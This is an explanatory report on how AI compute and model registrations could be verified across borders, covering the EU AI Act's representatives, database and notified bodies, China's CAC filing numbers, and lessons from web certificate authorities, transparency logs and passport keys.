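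The one-third rule is only indicative. The guidelines don't bind the courts, and the Court of Justice of the EU makes the final decision on what the Act means.

### A representative inside the Union

The Act covers anyone who places a general-purpose model on the EU market, wherever the company is based (Osborne Clarke, *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). This is hard to enforce against a company with no office in Europe, so Article 54 requires a developer based outside the EU to appoint an authorised representative established in the Union before it offers its model there. Developers of open-source models are exempt unless the model has systemic risk.

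The representative checks that the developer has drawn up its technical documentation and met its other duties. It keeps a copy for ten years and gives it on request to the AI Office, the Commission department that supervises general-purpose models. The documentation includes the compute used in training. If the representative believes that the developer is breaking the Act, it must resign and tell the AI Office why.

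This is an advantage for a verifier in the EU, because the Commission can obtain the file from a company within its own territory without help from the governments of A and B. Article 22 also requires foreign developers of high-risk systems to appoint a representative. But a representative knows mostly what the developer tells it. It can confirm that a document gives a figure of 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP, but would have difficulty confirming that the figure is right.

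### Can the Commission check the figure?

The developer supplies everything in the notice, a weakness the American designs share. To address this, the Commission can now demand evidence and punish false statements. Since 2 August 2026 the AI Office has been able to request technical documents, run its own evaluations, order corrections and impose fines, as Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026) reports.

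The AI Office used the first of these powers within a month. According to Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*, it sent formal requests for information on 29 August. Some concerned safety, security and outside evaluations. Others went to more than 30 companies that had not published summaries of their training data. OpenAI and Anthropic received requests, according to cash.ch's *Brüssel fordert Infos von OpenAI und Anthropic wegen KI-Angriffen*. Mondaq does not list compute totals among the subjects of the requests.

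Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. A developer with a turnover of €600 million would risk a fine of €18 million, compared with at most $365,000 for being absent from New York's list for a year. Developers can also be fined for incorrect or misleading answers, so one that misstates its compute figure takes a second risk if it repeats the figure when questioned.

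This is a much stronger position than New York's, but the evidence still comes mainly from the developer. The AI Office can ask the developer for both cloud providers' invoices and usage logs, which are harder to falsify than a single total. It can't use the same power to question the cloud providers, because Article 91 applies to model providers. The Omnibus lets officials enter business premises and copy records, but only when supervising certain AI systems, and only on premises in the Union. If A and B are outside the EU, officials can't use this power to enter their data centres.

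The Commission has opened one channel for whistleblowers and another for companies that build on someone else's model and suspect it of breaking the rules. Financial Express' *Europe's stricter AI rules to kick in from August 2* reports that the AI Office has also hired 38 more staff.

The Commission can also designate a model on the basis of its capabilities, which is a better safeguard against hiding a model altogether. Even if the developer of the split run filed nothing, a model that performed like the leading ones would attract attention. To keep the model hidden, the developer would also have to sell it in Europe without anybody in the industry asking how it was made. If the developer did file, it would have to understate its total compute by a factor of 15 to escape the presumption. Reporting only one site wouldn't be enough, since 0.9 × 10^26 and 0.6 × 10^26 are both far above 10^25.

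The law is much less suited to establishing the exact amount. Suppose the developer reports only the 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP from A. Its duties in the EU are the same as they would be at 1.5 × 10^26, so the Commission has little reason to dispute the number. In a country with a threshold of 10^26, the difference would determine whether the model crosses it. If that country took the figure from the EU's file, it would be relying on a number that the Commission had not needed to check.

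A foreign regulator might not see the notice that a developer sends to the Commission. It could learn from the published list that a model has systemic risk, but Article 52 doesn't require the list to include compute. Article 78 lets the Commission share confidential information with foreign regulators if they have a confidentiality arrangement with it. Without one, the regulator would have to ask the developer for a copy of the notice.

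### The database of high-risk systems

The database covers systems that the Act treats as high-risk because of where people use them, such as schools, workplaces and policing. Under the European Commission's *Article 71*, the developer or its authorised representative enters the system in the database. A public authority that uses a high-risk system enters that use separately, but a private company that uses one has no such duty.

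The European Commission's *Frequently Asked Questions*, written for a prototype of the database, lists what a developer must supply. The developer proves its identity with documents that vary by member state. For each system, it uploads instructions for use and a declaration of conformity, its own statement that the system meets the Act's requirements. It adds an assessor's certificate only for certain biometric systems, which identify or classify people by their bodies, so for most entries the developer is both the issuer and the holder.

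Most of the database will be public and machine-readable, so a foreign authority could search it without asking permission. Systems for law enforcement, migration and border control go into a restricted section. Systems being tested in real-world conditions also go there, unless the developer agrees to publication. Operators of systems that control critical infrastructure, such as water and electricity, don't appear in the EU database because those systems belong in national registers.

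Annex VIII of the Act does not include training compute in the information required on registration. If the developer of the split run sold a recruitment tool built on its model, a regulator could learn the tool's name, purpose and instructions from the database, but nothing about the two sites.

A company can decide that its system poses no significant risk, even though it belongs to a high-risk category. The company must still register the system, so that authorities can find systems whose developers have exempted themselves. The Commission wanted to abolish this duty. Industry largely welcomed the idea, while civil society groups and some legislators saw a loophole, according to *A view from Brussels* by the IAPP, an association of privacy professionals. Parliament and the member states kept the duty, according to the law firm Pinsent Masons.

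The Omnibus shortened the form by removing two items, the summary of why the developer considers its system exempt and the list of member states where the system is available. A regulator can still request the full reasoning, but has less information for identifying doubtful cases.

### A database that has not opened

The prototype's home page, *Welcome to the High-Risk AI Systems Database*, describes it as the official database, under a banner marked "POC", for proof of concept. The European Commission's *High-risk AI systems* page shows 23 results, among them "AI_BIAS" from a company called "AI Bias Provider". The results look like test entries, so they are not a reliable guide to what is on the market.

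Henning (2026), in *Civil society warns EU AI Act delays weaken critical safeguards*, reported that the real database would probably not open until the second half of 2027. Henning also noted that the Omnibus postponed most rules on high-risk systems but not Article 49, the separate duty to register them, so companies could have to register from 2 August 2026 in a database that didn't exist.

Article 49 arguably doesn't oblige anyone to register a system in this database until 2 December 2027, because the Omnibus postponed Article 6, which determines what counts as a high-risk system, until that date. The Omnibus does not explicitly settle the matter.

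A system on the market before the new date comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly, and the developer may keep selling more units of the same design. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design does not change. Sergey Lagodinsky, a member of the European Parliament, warned in Tech Policy Press' *EU's AI Act Delays Let High-Risk Systems Dodge Oversight* that the exemption gives companies an incentive to launch their riskiest products early.

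### Who certifies, and who supervises the certifiers

The certificate is the only one of these records that requires someone other than the developer to examine the product. The assessors, called notified bodies, are often private companies, and many already test medical devices or lifts under other EU laws. They assess AI systems rather than general-purpose models, so they will not certify how much compute went into a general-purpose model.

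Each member state appoints a notifying authority, which examines each assessor's competence and its independence from the companies it assesses. If satisfied, the authority notifies the Commission and the other states, which have a short period to object. The Commission then gives the assessor a number and adds it to a public list. The notifying authority continues to supervise the assessor and can restrict, suspend or withdraw the assessor's designation.

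This chain lets a hospital in Portugal rely on a certificate from an assessor in Germany that it has never heard of. The hospital finds the assessor on the Commission's list, which relies on the German authority's assurance, and EU law obliges Portugal to accept the certificate. The trust anchor is therefore an institution rather than a cryptographic key. This works because both countries are bound by the same law and court, unlike A, B and C in the split run.

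A certificate for a system in the database's categories lasts at most four years, and one for AI in a regulated product at most five. If a notified body finds that a system no longer meets the requirements, the body can suspend or withdraw the certificate unless the developer corrects the fault in time. It must inform its notifying authority and the other notified bodies. It doesn't have to tell regulators outside the EU, who have no obvious place to find this information until the database opens.

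If a notified body loses its designation, its certificates don't all lapse at once, because that would punish developers for the body's failure. Some can remain valid for nine months if the national authority sees no risk and another notified body takes over responsibility for them.

Few AI systems will need a certificate. Of the categories in the database, only biometrics can require one, and developers in the other categories assess their own systems. AI that is a safety component of a regulated product follows that product's rules, which sometimes also allow self-assessment.

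### Uneven assessors

A developer that needs a certificate can usually choose any notified body in the Union, and it pays the body it chooses. Each of the 27 member states supervises its own notified bodies, so the developer may well pick the most lenient one.

The Act has some protection against this. All notified bodies must meet the same requirements, and the Commission can investigate one whose competence is in doubt. If the member state does nothing, the Commission can itself suspend or withdraw the body's designation. The Omnibus adds a list of codes that limits what each body may assess. A body examining software that infers emotions from video, for instance, would need the code for emotion recognition and presumably the one for image and video.

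Under the Omnibus, the AI Office is responsible for any outside assessment required for a high-risk system that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, with exceptions for regulated products and a few other cases. The Commission must delegate this work to notified bodies, which act on its behalf, and can end the delegation immediately if they do it badly. The developer still pays the assessor directly but presumably no longer chooses it, which removes much of the assessor's incentive to be lenient.

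None of this has been properly tested. How many notified bodies member states had designated for AI by late 2026 is uncertain, but the Omnibus suggests there were probably few. Its preamble attributes part of the postponement to delays in setting up national assessment arrangements, and the codes that states must use to describe an assessor's scope have existed only since July 2026. As a stopgap, assessors already notified under certain product laws may examine AI in those products if they meet some of the Act's conditions, but they must apply for full designation by 28 January 2028.

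### Assessors outside the Union

Article 39 allows assessors from other countries to do the work of notified bodies if their country has an agreement with the EU and they meet the requirements for European notified bodies or ensure an equivalent level of compliance. Even a competent laboratory can't apply by itself if its country has no agreement.

This is mutual recognition of assessors. The laboratory in A would still examine the system against the EU's requirements, and A's own rules for AI could be quite different. Such an agreement is easier to reach than one in which each side accepts the other's standards. Supervision is the hard part, because the EU can order a member state to correct a poor assessor and take it to court if it refuses, but with A it would have only the remedies in the agreement and, as a last resort, the threat of suspending it. Accreditation networks, in which national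 bodies check one another's work, could supply some of the missing oversight.

Even a working agreement would change little for the split run. A laboratory in A could certify a biometric product built on the model, and the certificate would be valid throughout the EU. But the laboratory could not use Article 39 to certify the 0.9 × 10^26 FLOP that the developer used in A, because European law has no compute certificate.

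## China's filing numbers for generative AI services

The Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), the country's internet regulator, already keeps a public list of AI services that officials have reviewed, with numbers that let people check whether a product is built on one of them. The American design of 2024 had a similar aim when it required businesses to use only registered models, but that requirement was never put into practice. Chinese officials test a service before the CAC issues a number, but they mainly check the content of its answers, so a foreign regulator can learn very little about training compute from the number.

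### Three procedures under one regulator

The oldest procedure is the algorithm filing. Since March 2022, companies whose recommendation algorithms could sway public opinion or mobilise people have had to file a description and a self-assessment within ten working days of launching the service. A regulation of late 2022 extended the requirement to "deep synthesis", which largely overlaps with generative AI, and to companies that supply the technology to others. *SB 1047 with Socialist Characteristics*, Bit Wise's analysis for the newsletter ChinaTalk, describes this filing as largely a formality.

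In July 2023 the CAC (国家互联网信息办公室) and six other government bodies issued the Interim Measures for generative AI services (*生成式人工智能服务管理暂行办法*), which took effect that August. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company or university that develops a model without offering it to that public is exempt, regardless of the model's size.

Article 17 of the Measures requires services that could influence public opinion to complete a security assessment and an algorithm filing, which appears to be the existing procedure. In practice, the CAC also built a second, much stricter review for generative AI and ran it alongside the first. One Chinese lawyer told Bit Wise that the practice had started first and that formal law-making might follow.

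The lightest procedure is for applications that directly call a model somebody else has already filed, for example a shopping app that sends customers' questions to another company's chatbot. A local office of the regulator registers the application and gives it a "launch number" instead of a filing number.

### From application to number

广州市工业和信息化局's *广州市算法备案、大模型备案及登记指引*, a guide from the industry bureau of the southern city of Guangzhou, sets out the full filing:

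1. The company contacts the provincial cyberspace office and collects a form.
2. It assesses its own service, writes up the results and creates test accounts for officials.
3. The provincial office reviews the documents and tests the model. If the model fails, the company corrects the documents or adjusts the model and submits it again.
4. The CAC reviews the documents a second time and carries out its own technical evaluation. If it is satisfied, it issues a filing number. If not, the company has to file again.
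5. The CAC publishes the number on its website.

The company submits details of its training data, its rules for labelling data, a list of blocked keywords and a set of test questions. It must also provide test accounts with and without its extra content controls, presumably so that officials can compare the model's raw answers with what users would see. An application that only needs registration can omit the security assessment report.

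A national standard in force since November 2025 sets out the details of the assessment. *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2026), a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, lists 31 risks. They include inciting people to overthrow the socialist system, discrimination, breach of copyright and unreliable medical information. The company needs a bank of at least 2,000 test questions, with at least 50 for each of the 17 political and discrimination risks and at least 20 for each of the other 14. Those minimums add up to 1,130, so the company has some freedom in choosing the remaining questions.

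At least 90% of the model's sampled answers must be free of all 31 risks. A model could therefore pass with prohibited material in 100 of 1,000 sampled answers. The rule applies to answers before any filtering, and the company can use keyword filters to catch some of the prohibited material.

Companies also need 500 questions that the model should refuse and 500 that it should answer. The second group covers subjects such as China's political system, history and culture, so a company cannot pass by making its model refuse anything sensitive.

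In the self-assessment, the company writes the questions and may also use them to improve the model, so a good score could mean only that the model has learned the test. The officials' own tests are therefore better evidence, but there is no official account of what they contain. Some lawyers told Bit Wise that the CAC had outsourced these tests to other organisations, and the lawyers disagreed about whether provincial offices test models themselves or just forward the papers.

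### Looking up an application

An application must show the name and number of the filed model it uses, either in a prominent place or on its product page, according to Mondaq's 2026 legal article *企业AI备案了吗？* ("Has your company filed its AI?"). Guangzhou's industry bureau writes only that companies "may" display the number.

Anyone, including a regulator in another country, can compare a filing number with the Cyberspace Administration of China's (CAC) list without Chinese help. When the list first appeared in April 2024, it gave each model's name, the company that filed it, its region and its number, according to DataGuidance's *China* (2024).

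Checking a filing number catches invented numbers but may miss copied ones. The number is plain text with no digital signature, and an application that uses another company's model is supposed to display that company's number. The launch number helps because a local office has linked it to a particular application. Neither number proves that the application sends its queries to the model it names.

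In September 2026, the Chinese industry ministry added three filing numbers to its records for recent iPhones, one for Apple's own AI and two for models from the Chinese company Alibaba, according to etnet's *【ＡＩ】蘋果多款國行版iPhone新增大模型備案編號，包括Apple智能、通義萬相、通義千問* (2026). The records for the iPhone 15 and 15 Plus, which do not support Apple's AI, did not change. Buyers can therefore check which filed models a phone uses in a second government body's records.

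It is less clear how consistently app stores check. *生成式人工智能服务算法备案和安全评估要求初步分析* (解 and 赵, 2023) reports that a leading store, which it doesn't name, removed nearly 100 ChatGPT-related apps in July 2023. The store told developers they lacked permits required in China, including one from the industry ministry. This shows that a store can enforce permit requirements, but the removals happened before the Interim Measures took effect, so the store can't have been checking the filing numbers that exist today.

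The evidence of pressure from officials is better. Mondaq's *2025年中国人工智能治理的关键进展* reports that in 2025 the Shanghai office had 15 large platforms, among them the video site Bilibili and the shopping site Pinduoduo, remove AI products that broke the rules, including unfiled ones. In April 2026 the CAC began a national campaign with missing filings and registrations among its first targets. In the first phase, officials took action against more than 14,000 websites, apps and other AI products. That figure covers every kind of violation, so the number of unfiled products among them is unknown.

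### How fast the list has grown

The CAC's totals below come from Digital Policy Alert's *Published CAC Domestic Generative AI Services Filing List* (2024), MLex's *China's generative AI registry expands as filings, registrations surge in 2025* (2026) and ABC Color's *China eleva a 1.245 los servicios de IA generativa registrados* (2026).

| End of | Filed services | Registered applications |
|---|---|---|
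| December 2024 | 302 | 105 |
| December 2025 | 748 | 435 |
| August 2026 | 1,112 | 731 |
| October 2026 | 1,245 | 955 |

Filed services roughly quadrupled in 22 months, while registered applications grew ninefold. There are still fewer registered applications than filed services, even though a single model can support thousands of products, so many applications are probably unregistered. ABC Color points out that the totals are not counts of models or companies either.

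The CAC's total rose by exactly the number of services it added, both in 2025 (446) and in September and October 2026 (133). Either no filing ended in those periods or the CAC doesn't subtract those that did. The Interim Measures provide for cancelling a filing, but an app store that relies on the published totals and lists of new entries might not notice a cancellation.

### What the number vouches for

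A filing number means that officials reviewed a service's documents, tested its answers and found them acceptable. The review covers some technical security issues as well as censorship, since the standard calls for companies to check for software vulnerabilities and for hidden backdoors in their models.

None of the 31 risks concerns training compute or dangerous capabilities, such as how much a model could help someone make a biological weapon or break into a network. The test bank could include a question about weapons as a request for prohibited content, but a refusal would then count as a pass even if a determined user could still get the information from the model.

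Mondaq warns companies that a filing doesn't endorse everything about a product's legality and that a major change to the product may require an updated filing. The number also belongs to a named service rather than a fixed set of model parameters, so a buyer can't tell from it whether the model has changed since officials tested it. People can easily take the number as a broader assurance. After seven phone makers obtained numbers in July 2026 for AI that runs on their devices, *苹果华为三星等品牌7款手机端侧生成式人工智能服务已备案*, an article on the technology site 天极网, said the filings had verified the AI's technical safety and lawful content.

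### A register or a licence

Scholars disagree about whether the filing system amounts to registration or licensing. Bit Wise quotes Angela Huyue Zhang, who reports that lawyers have seen many companies merely register their security assessments with local offices, without needing a licence. Matt Sheehan argues that regulators turned registration into something close to licensing by withholding acceptance until they were satisfied with a model. The difference matters because licensing lets regulators stop companies rather than only record what they do.

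Sheehan's argument is stronger for the full service filing. The Guangzhou procedure lets officials at two levels withhold a number, and the lawyers Bit Wise interviewed in 2024 described repeated rounds of adjustment before a model could go online. Unlike the registrar in the 2023 American proposal, the CAC can reject a model because of its answers. Zhang's description fits the algorithm filing well, and the registration of applications probably falls between the two.

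Hard evidence on refusals is scarce because the CAC publishes only successful filings. One lawyer said that companies can't really fail because they can always adjust the model and try again, though some may keep doing so for a long time. The Chinese news outlet 36kr counted 305 models in May 2024, of which about 45% had filed. Academic institutions had developed 60 of the 305 and may never have wanted to offer them to the public. Even if none of those 60 had filed, roughly 100 other models had no filing number, and the count doesn't show whether officials had refused them, were still reviewing them or had never received an application.

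Filing may have become faster. Officials in Beijing said in February 2026 that the average filing there now took two months, after they began giving companies individual guidance, according to gmt8press' *The average duration of filing has been reduced to 2 months* (2026). Apple didn't complete its filing until 8 July 2026, but its filing number contains the digits 20250616, which look like a date in June 2025. If the digits record when the application began, the process took almost 13 months.

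### Foreign models and foreign regulators

The Interim Measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China, wherever the developer is based, so a foreign developer needs a filing to serve users there. Foreign companies can obtain one. Apple and Samsung were among the seven phone makers with filings, and Apple filed through a company in Shanghai.

A foreign company can go through the lighter registration if it builds its product on a Chinese model that already has a filing, according to *The Complete Guide to China's AIGC Registration* by AppInChina, a business that helps foreign companies enter the Chinese market. Products built on unfiled foreign models don't qualify for this registration. A company that runs an unfiled open-source model on its own servers and offers it to the public generally needs a full filing, even if it didn't train the model.

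No foreign government is known to accept a Chinese filing number in place of its own procedure, and neither New York's Act nor the EU's provides for this. Foreign governments would have little reason to accept one, since they do not need to know whether a model complies with China's political content rules.

The Chinese government keeps a separate record for models that leave the country. 联合早报's *中国官媒：DeepSeek和MiniMax完成AI模型出海登记* reported in October 2026 that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for releasing models openly and licensing them abroad. MiniMax said it had registered with the commerce ministry under the rules on technology exports. A foreign regulator who wanted to know whether a Chinese model had left the country lawfully would have to check the ministry's record, not the CAC's list.

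### The split run with China as the buyer's country

Suppose country C is China and the developer of the split run wants to offer a chatbot there. Officials can test the chatbot themselves without help from A or B, which is an advantage over New York's disclosures and the EU's notices. The developer could give the test accounts a more cautious version than the public gets, but officials can repeat their questions on the public version after launch.

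Testing a model's answers won't reveal how much compute was used to train it. Guangzhou's list of filing materials does not mention training compute, and the standard sets no threshold for it, so leaving out one of the two sites would not affect the result. The public list would show the chatbot's name and filing number but neither site.

One company might train the model in A and file it in China, and a second might train it further in B before offering it to the Chinese public. According to Mondaq, the second company needs its own filing if it has substantially changed the model and controls the result independently. Adding 0.6 × 10^26 FLOP of training would almost certainly count as a substantial change. China has no numerical test like the EU's one-third rule, so for smaller changes the company has to judge whether the model's parameters and abilities have changed enough. If it decides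 that they haven't, its product may display the first company's filing number even though officials never tested the modified model.

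## Certificates that already cross borders: websites, passports and security products

Three systems older than AI registration, each with a different trust anchor, let people rely on foreign certificates every day. Browsers check the certificates of foreign websites, border officers check the signatures on foreign passports, and governments buy security products that a foreign agency has certified. By contrast, New York's list of developers and China's filing numbers carry no digital signature, and no country outside the European Union has to accept an EU certificate.

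| | Websites | Electronic passports | Security products |
|---|---|---|---|
| Issuer | Certificate authorities, mostly companies | States | National certification bodies |
| What the certificate vouches for | The holder controls a site's name | The state issued this passport with these details | A laboratory examined the product to a stated depth |
| Trust anchor | Keys chosen by makers of browsers and operating systems | Each state's own root key | Agencies that have passed an assessment by their peers |

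### Browser makers choose whom to trust

A browser accepts a website's certificate if a chain of signatures leads back to an authority in its root store, a list of trusted authorities that comes with the browser or the operating system. Google, Mozilla, Apple and Microsoft keep the most widely used root stores. A user in Brazil can connect safely to a shop in Japan that got its certificate from an authority in Belgium, without any agreement among the three governments.

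Before signing a certificate, the authority checks that the applicant controls the site's name. It typically gives the applicant a random code to place on the site or in the name's public records, then looks for the code over the internet. Industry rules now require authorities to repeat this check from several points on the network, according to The Hacker News' *Google Chrome to Distrust Two Certificate Authorities Over Compliance and Conduct Issues* (2025).

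With few exceptions, an authority in the root store can sign certificates for any site in the world. An authority in India can issue one for a Canadian bank it has no dealings with, and browsers will accept it. The safety of every site therefore depends on the weakest authority in the store. McKernon and colleagues model the developer certificates in their registry design on this system, but each national registry would presumably sign only for its own developers.

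### How DigiNotar failed

DigiNotar was a Dutch authority that signed certificates for websites and for the Dutch government. In 2011 an intruder used it to spy on people in Iran. *Black Tulip* (Hoogstraaten, Prins and colleagues, 2012) is the final report of the investigation by the security company Fox-IT.

The intruder broke into DigiNotar's outer network on 17 June 2011, reached the part that held the signing servers on 1 July and issued the first false certificate on 10 July. DigiNotar noticed the false certificates on 19 July, after staff repaired a routine test that checked issued certificates against the company's office records. It revoked the ones it found and by the end of the month believed it had contained the problem.

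It had missed one that covered Google's sites. In August somebody used that certificate to pose as Google to users in Iran, probably reading their email and collecting their passwords. The Chrome browser, which makes an extra check on certificates for Google's sites, blocked one Gmail user's connection. The attack became public on 28 August, when the user posted Chrome's warning on a Google help forum. DigiNotar revoked the certificate the next day. By then, browsers at 298,140 internet addresses had checked the certificate's validity with DigiNotar's server, and 95% of those addresses were in Iran. The number of people affected is less certain, because several people can share an address and some older browsers never made this check.

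The server had been answering "good" when those browsers checked the certificate. Prins (2011), in *DigiNotar Certificate Authority breach*, explains that the certificate's serial number was missing from DigiNotar's own records, and that a status server of this kind normally answers "good" for any number that the authority hasn't revoked. DigiNotar could not revoke the certificate because it didn't know it had signed it. On 1 September it changed the server to answer "revoked" for every number not on a list of known certificates.

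Investigators identified 531 false certificates, but there may have been more, because DigiNotar kept its logs on servers the intruder controlled, and the intruder had altered them. An independent auditor had checked the company every year against a European standard, according to *Operation Black Tulip*, a paper from the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA.

The Dutch government publicly withdrew its trust in DigiNotar on 3 September, and most browser makers that still trusted the company dropped it then too. A court declared DigiNotar bankrupt on 20 September. But its certificates for Dutch government services stayed valid until 28 September, and the tax administration kept some of its own after November, with extra security measures. A government that depends on an issuer can find it hard to stop using its certificates quickly.

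The intruder needed the keys of only one authority, a weakness that approval by several signers is meant to remove.

### Removing an authority that many sites depend on

DigiNotar was small. Symantec, an American company, ran authorities under brands such as VeriSign, Thawte and GeoTrust, and removing it took much longer.

In 2015 Symantec admitted that it had issued 23 test certificates for sites belonging to Google and four other organisations without their knowledge. *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (Sleevi, 2015) describes how Google found several more in a few minutes by searching public logs of certificates. Symantec looked again and found 164 certificates for other people's sites and 2,458 for domain names that nobody had ever registered.

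In January 2017 a public posting drew attention to another batch of questionable Symantec certificates. An investigation then showed that Symantec had let several other organisations issue certificates without proper oversight, and had known for some time that their security was poor (Google, *Chrome's Plan to Distrust Symantec Certificates*, 2017). Google put the number of wrongly issued certificates at 30,000, a figure Symantec called exaggerated and misleading (The Hacker News, 2017).

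Chrome then phased out its trust in Symantec's certificates, rejecting the oldest in April 2018 and the rest, as planned, that October, about 21 months after the posting. Website operators needed the time to get new certificates, or their visitors would have seen security warnings. Symantec sold its certificate business to another authority, DigiCert.

Google used a gentler method in June 2024, when it decided to drop Entrust over what it described as six years of compliance failures and unmet promises. It rejected only certificates issued after 11 November of that year, and older ones worked until they expired, according to Google's *Sustaining Digital Certificate Security* (2024). This method suits a careless issuer but would be dangerous after a theft of keys, because the thief may already hold false certificates from before the cut-off.

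In the summer of 2025, Google used the same method to end Chrome's trust in new certificates from Chunghwa Telecom, Taiwan's largest telecoms company, and Netlock, a Hungarian authority. No court or treaty body took part in either decision. Google, an American company, judged the two foreign issuers by its own published policy, and the change reached users worldwide with their next browser update. A business that disagrees can install the authority's key on its own machines, but few individuals would know how.

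Not all governments accept this arrangement. A 2024 EU regulation requires browsers to recognise certain website certificates from authorities that member states have approved, although browser makers may take precautionary measures after a security breach. States would probably object much more strongly if a foreign company decided whether their compute credentials could be trusted.

### Eight keys that anyone could guess

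A failure in October 2026 showed that serious security problems can still occur after 15 years of reform. A researcher who goes by Wayne sent browser makers a short message signed with the private keys of eight intermediate authorities belonging to eMudhra, an Indian company. An intermediate authority is a link in the chain between a root key and a website. Any of the compromised keys would have let an attacker impersonate any website or service, according to *eMudhra Intermediate CA Compromise* (2026), a page about the incident.

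The keys used elliptic-curve cryptography, another common signature method. The private key is a whole number d, and the public key is

Q = dG,

where G is a publicly known point on a curve and dG means G added to itself d times under the curve's own rule for addition. Anyone can compute Q from d. Going from Q back to d is impractical when d can take any of roughly 2^384, or 4 × 10^115, values. eMudhra had written its own script to move keys between two makes of secure hardware, and one line of it kept only the first byte of d. That left every affected key below 256, as iTnews' *eMudhra fiasco widens* reports. An attacker had only to compute G, 2G, 3G and so on until the result matched the public key. One of the private keys was the number 4, according to Free Press Journal's *Why Did Apple, Google, Microsoft, & Mozilla Block Certificates From Indian Firm eMudhra?*.

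The certificates had been public for about 18 months and had passed two rounds of auditing. eMudhra pointed out that the industry's rules didn't require anyone to test the strength of such keys. DigiNotar had also passed its audits, so a clean audit is weak evidence that an issuer's keys are safe. A test for such small keys takes less than a second. A scheme for AI credentials should at least have an outside party run automatic tests on every public key an issuer publishes.

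Chrome and Firefox blocked the certificates within hours, Apple after two days and Microsoft after three. Some command-line tools on Apple's computers kept accepting them until a later system update. The companies also chose different dates to stop trusting eMudhra's remaining certificates. A revocation can reach verifiers at different times even when everybody agrees on the facts. eMudhra has decided to leave the website certificate business.

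Nobody has found evidence of misuse. According to Singh's *Eight eMudhra certificate authority keys compromised*, no website certificate signed with the weak keys appeared in the public logs before Chrome blocked them. This is reassuring for browsers that require a log entry, but an attacker could have used an unlogged certificate against other software.

### How public logs expose false certificates

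The logs that exposed Symantec are part of Certificate Transparency, which engineers developed in response to the DigiNotar hack. Authorities submit the certificates they issue to logs run by several independent organisations. Each log returns a signed timestamp, which commits its operator to adding the certificate, normally within a day. Many browsers refuse a certificate unless it comes with timestamps from at least two logs. Anyone can search the logs, so site owners can look for certificates they never requested.

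The log's operator could be dishonest too, so the design makes it hard to delete or change an entry unnoticed. Take a log with four certificates, a, b, c and d, and a hash function H. The operator hashes each certificate, then hashes the results in pairs, and finally hashes the two pairs together:

left = H(H(a), H(b))

right = H(H(c), H(d))

root = H(left, right)

The operator signs and publishes the root. To prove that c is in the log, it supplies H(d) and the left-hand value. The verifier hashes c, combines the result with H(d) to get the right-hand value, combines that with the left-hand value, and checks that the outcome equals the root. Such a proof needs about log₂ n hashes for a log with n certificates, so 30 are enough for a billion. If the operator later changes c, the root changes and conflicts with the one it signed earlier. The operator could still show different roots to different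 people, who would discover this only by comparing the roots they received.

Logging doesn't stop an authority from issuing a false certificate, and someone has to check the log to find it. Between February 2024 and August 2025 Fina, a Croatian authority, issued 12 certificates for the address 1.1.1.1. The American internet company Cloudflare uses that address for a service that translates website names into numerical addresses. Fina had used the address for internal tests. All 12 certificates were in public logs, but Cloudflare learned of them only in September 2025, after outsiders had noticed.

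Cloudflare runs such logs itself and alerts its customers to false certificates. It admits in *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) that its alerts did not cover numerical addresses and that it hadn't switched them on for all its own names because there were too many alerts to read. It found no sign of abuse. Chrome, Firefox and Apple's devices did not trust Fina by default, but Microsoft's software did. Cloudflare also considers the discovery partly luck, because most software that uses the service doesn't require a log entry, so Fina could have left the certificates out of the logs.

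The logs also make it practical to reject an authority's new certificates while accepting its old ones. An authority could put a false date on a certificate to get around Google's cut-off, so Google uses the logs' timestamps, which the authority can't backdate without a log operator's help.

### Logs for other signed statements

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, has extended the idea beyond websites under the name Supply Chain Integrity, Transparency and Trust (SCITT). The statement can be anything that an issuer is willing to sign, such as a list of the components in a piece of software or a laboratory's test report. Registration works as follows:

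1. The issuer signs the statement and sends it to a transparency service, the organisation that runs the log.
2. The service checks the signature and whether the statement meets its published rules on who may register what.
3. The service adds the statement to an append-only log and returns a signed proof of the entry.
4. The holder presents the statement together with the proof, and the verifier can check both without contacting the issuer or the service.

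SCITT is a general specification, and no government is known to use it for compute credentials, but it would suit them. Suppose that C accepts a compute statement only with proof that it is in a log, and that each entry carries an identifier for the model. If the provider in A showed C a figure of 0.5 × 10^26 FLOP and its own government 0.9 × 10^26, it would leave two conflicting entries. If the provider in B used the same identifier for its 0.6 × 10^26, C could find both providers' entries and add them up. The most useful thing that AI credentials could borrow from websites is a public log that lets a verifier see everything an issuer has signed, not only what the holder chooses to present.

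Because of confidentiality, providers might agree to log only a digest of each statement. The digest would still expose a later change, but C could check only the statements that somebody gave it and would have no way to find the one from B.

Even a fully public log of compute use would catch fewer false statements than the logs of website certificates do. Anyone can test remotely, in seconds, whether a website controls its name, but nobody in C can query a data centre in A to find out how much compute a training run used last spring. The people who read the logs also have different motives. A bank that finds a false certificate for its site knows it is false and wants it removed. A developer would also know if the log understated its compute, but would have no reason to complain.

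A log also preserves any figure entered in it, whether true or false. Sokolov (2026), in *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence*, considers signed records of an AI agent's actions that may have been written by different software from what the operator claims to run. He proposes adding a hardware measurement that the operator can't rewrite, but has tried the method only on a simulated security chip.

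### Passports: a root key for every state

An electronic passport has a chip that holds the details on the printed page, including the photograph. The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO), a UN agency, sets the standard. Each issuing state has a root key, which it uses to sign certificates for the keys that sign individual passports. A passport scanner at a foreign border checks the passport's signature and follows the chain of certificates to the issuing state's root key.

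Each state's root key validates only that state's passports. A thief who stole Portugal's root key could produce false Portuguese passports but not Japanese ones. The intruder at DigiNotar, by contrast, could produce certificates for Google, Facebook and the CIA. A government also doesn't have to let any foreign body sign its citizens' passports, which is probably a large part of why states that distrust one another can use the same system.

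A border service still has to obtain other states' root keys and confirm they are genuine. Handing keys over in person becomes laborious as membership grows. If every pair among 140 states exchanged keys, that would take 140 × 139 / 2 = 9,730 exchanges. A state can shorten the work by using a master list, in which another state publishes and signs all the root certificates it has accepted. Anyone who uses the list Germany publishes, for example, is trusting Germany's checks as well as its signature.

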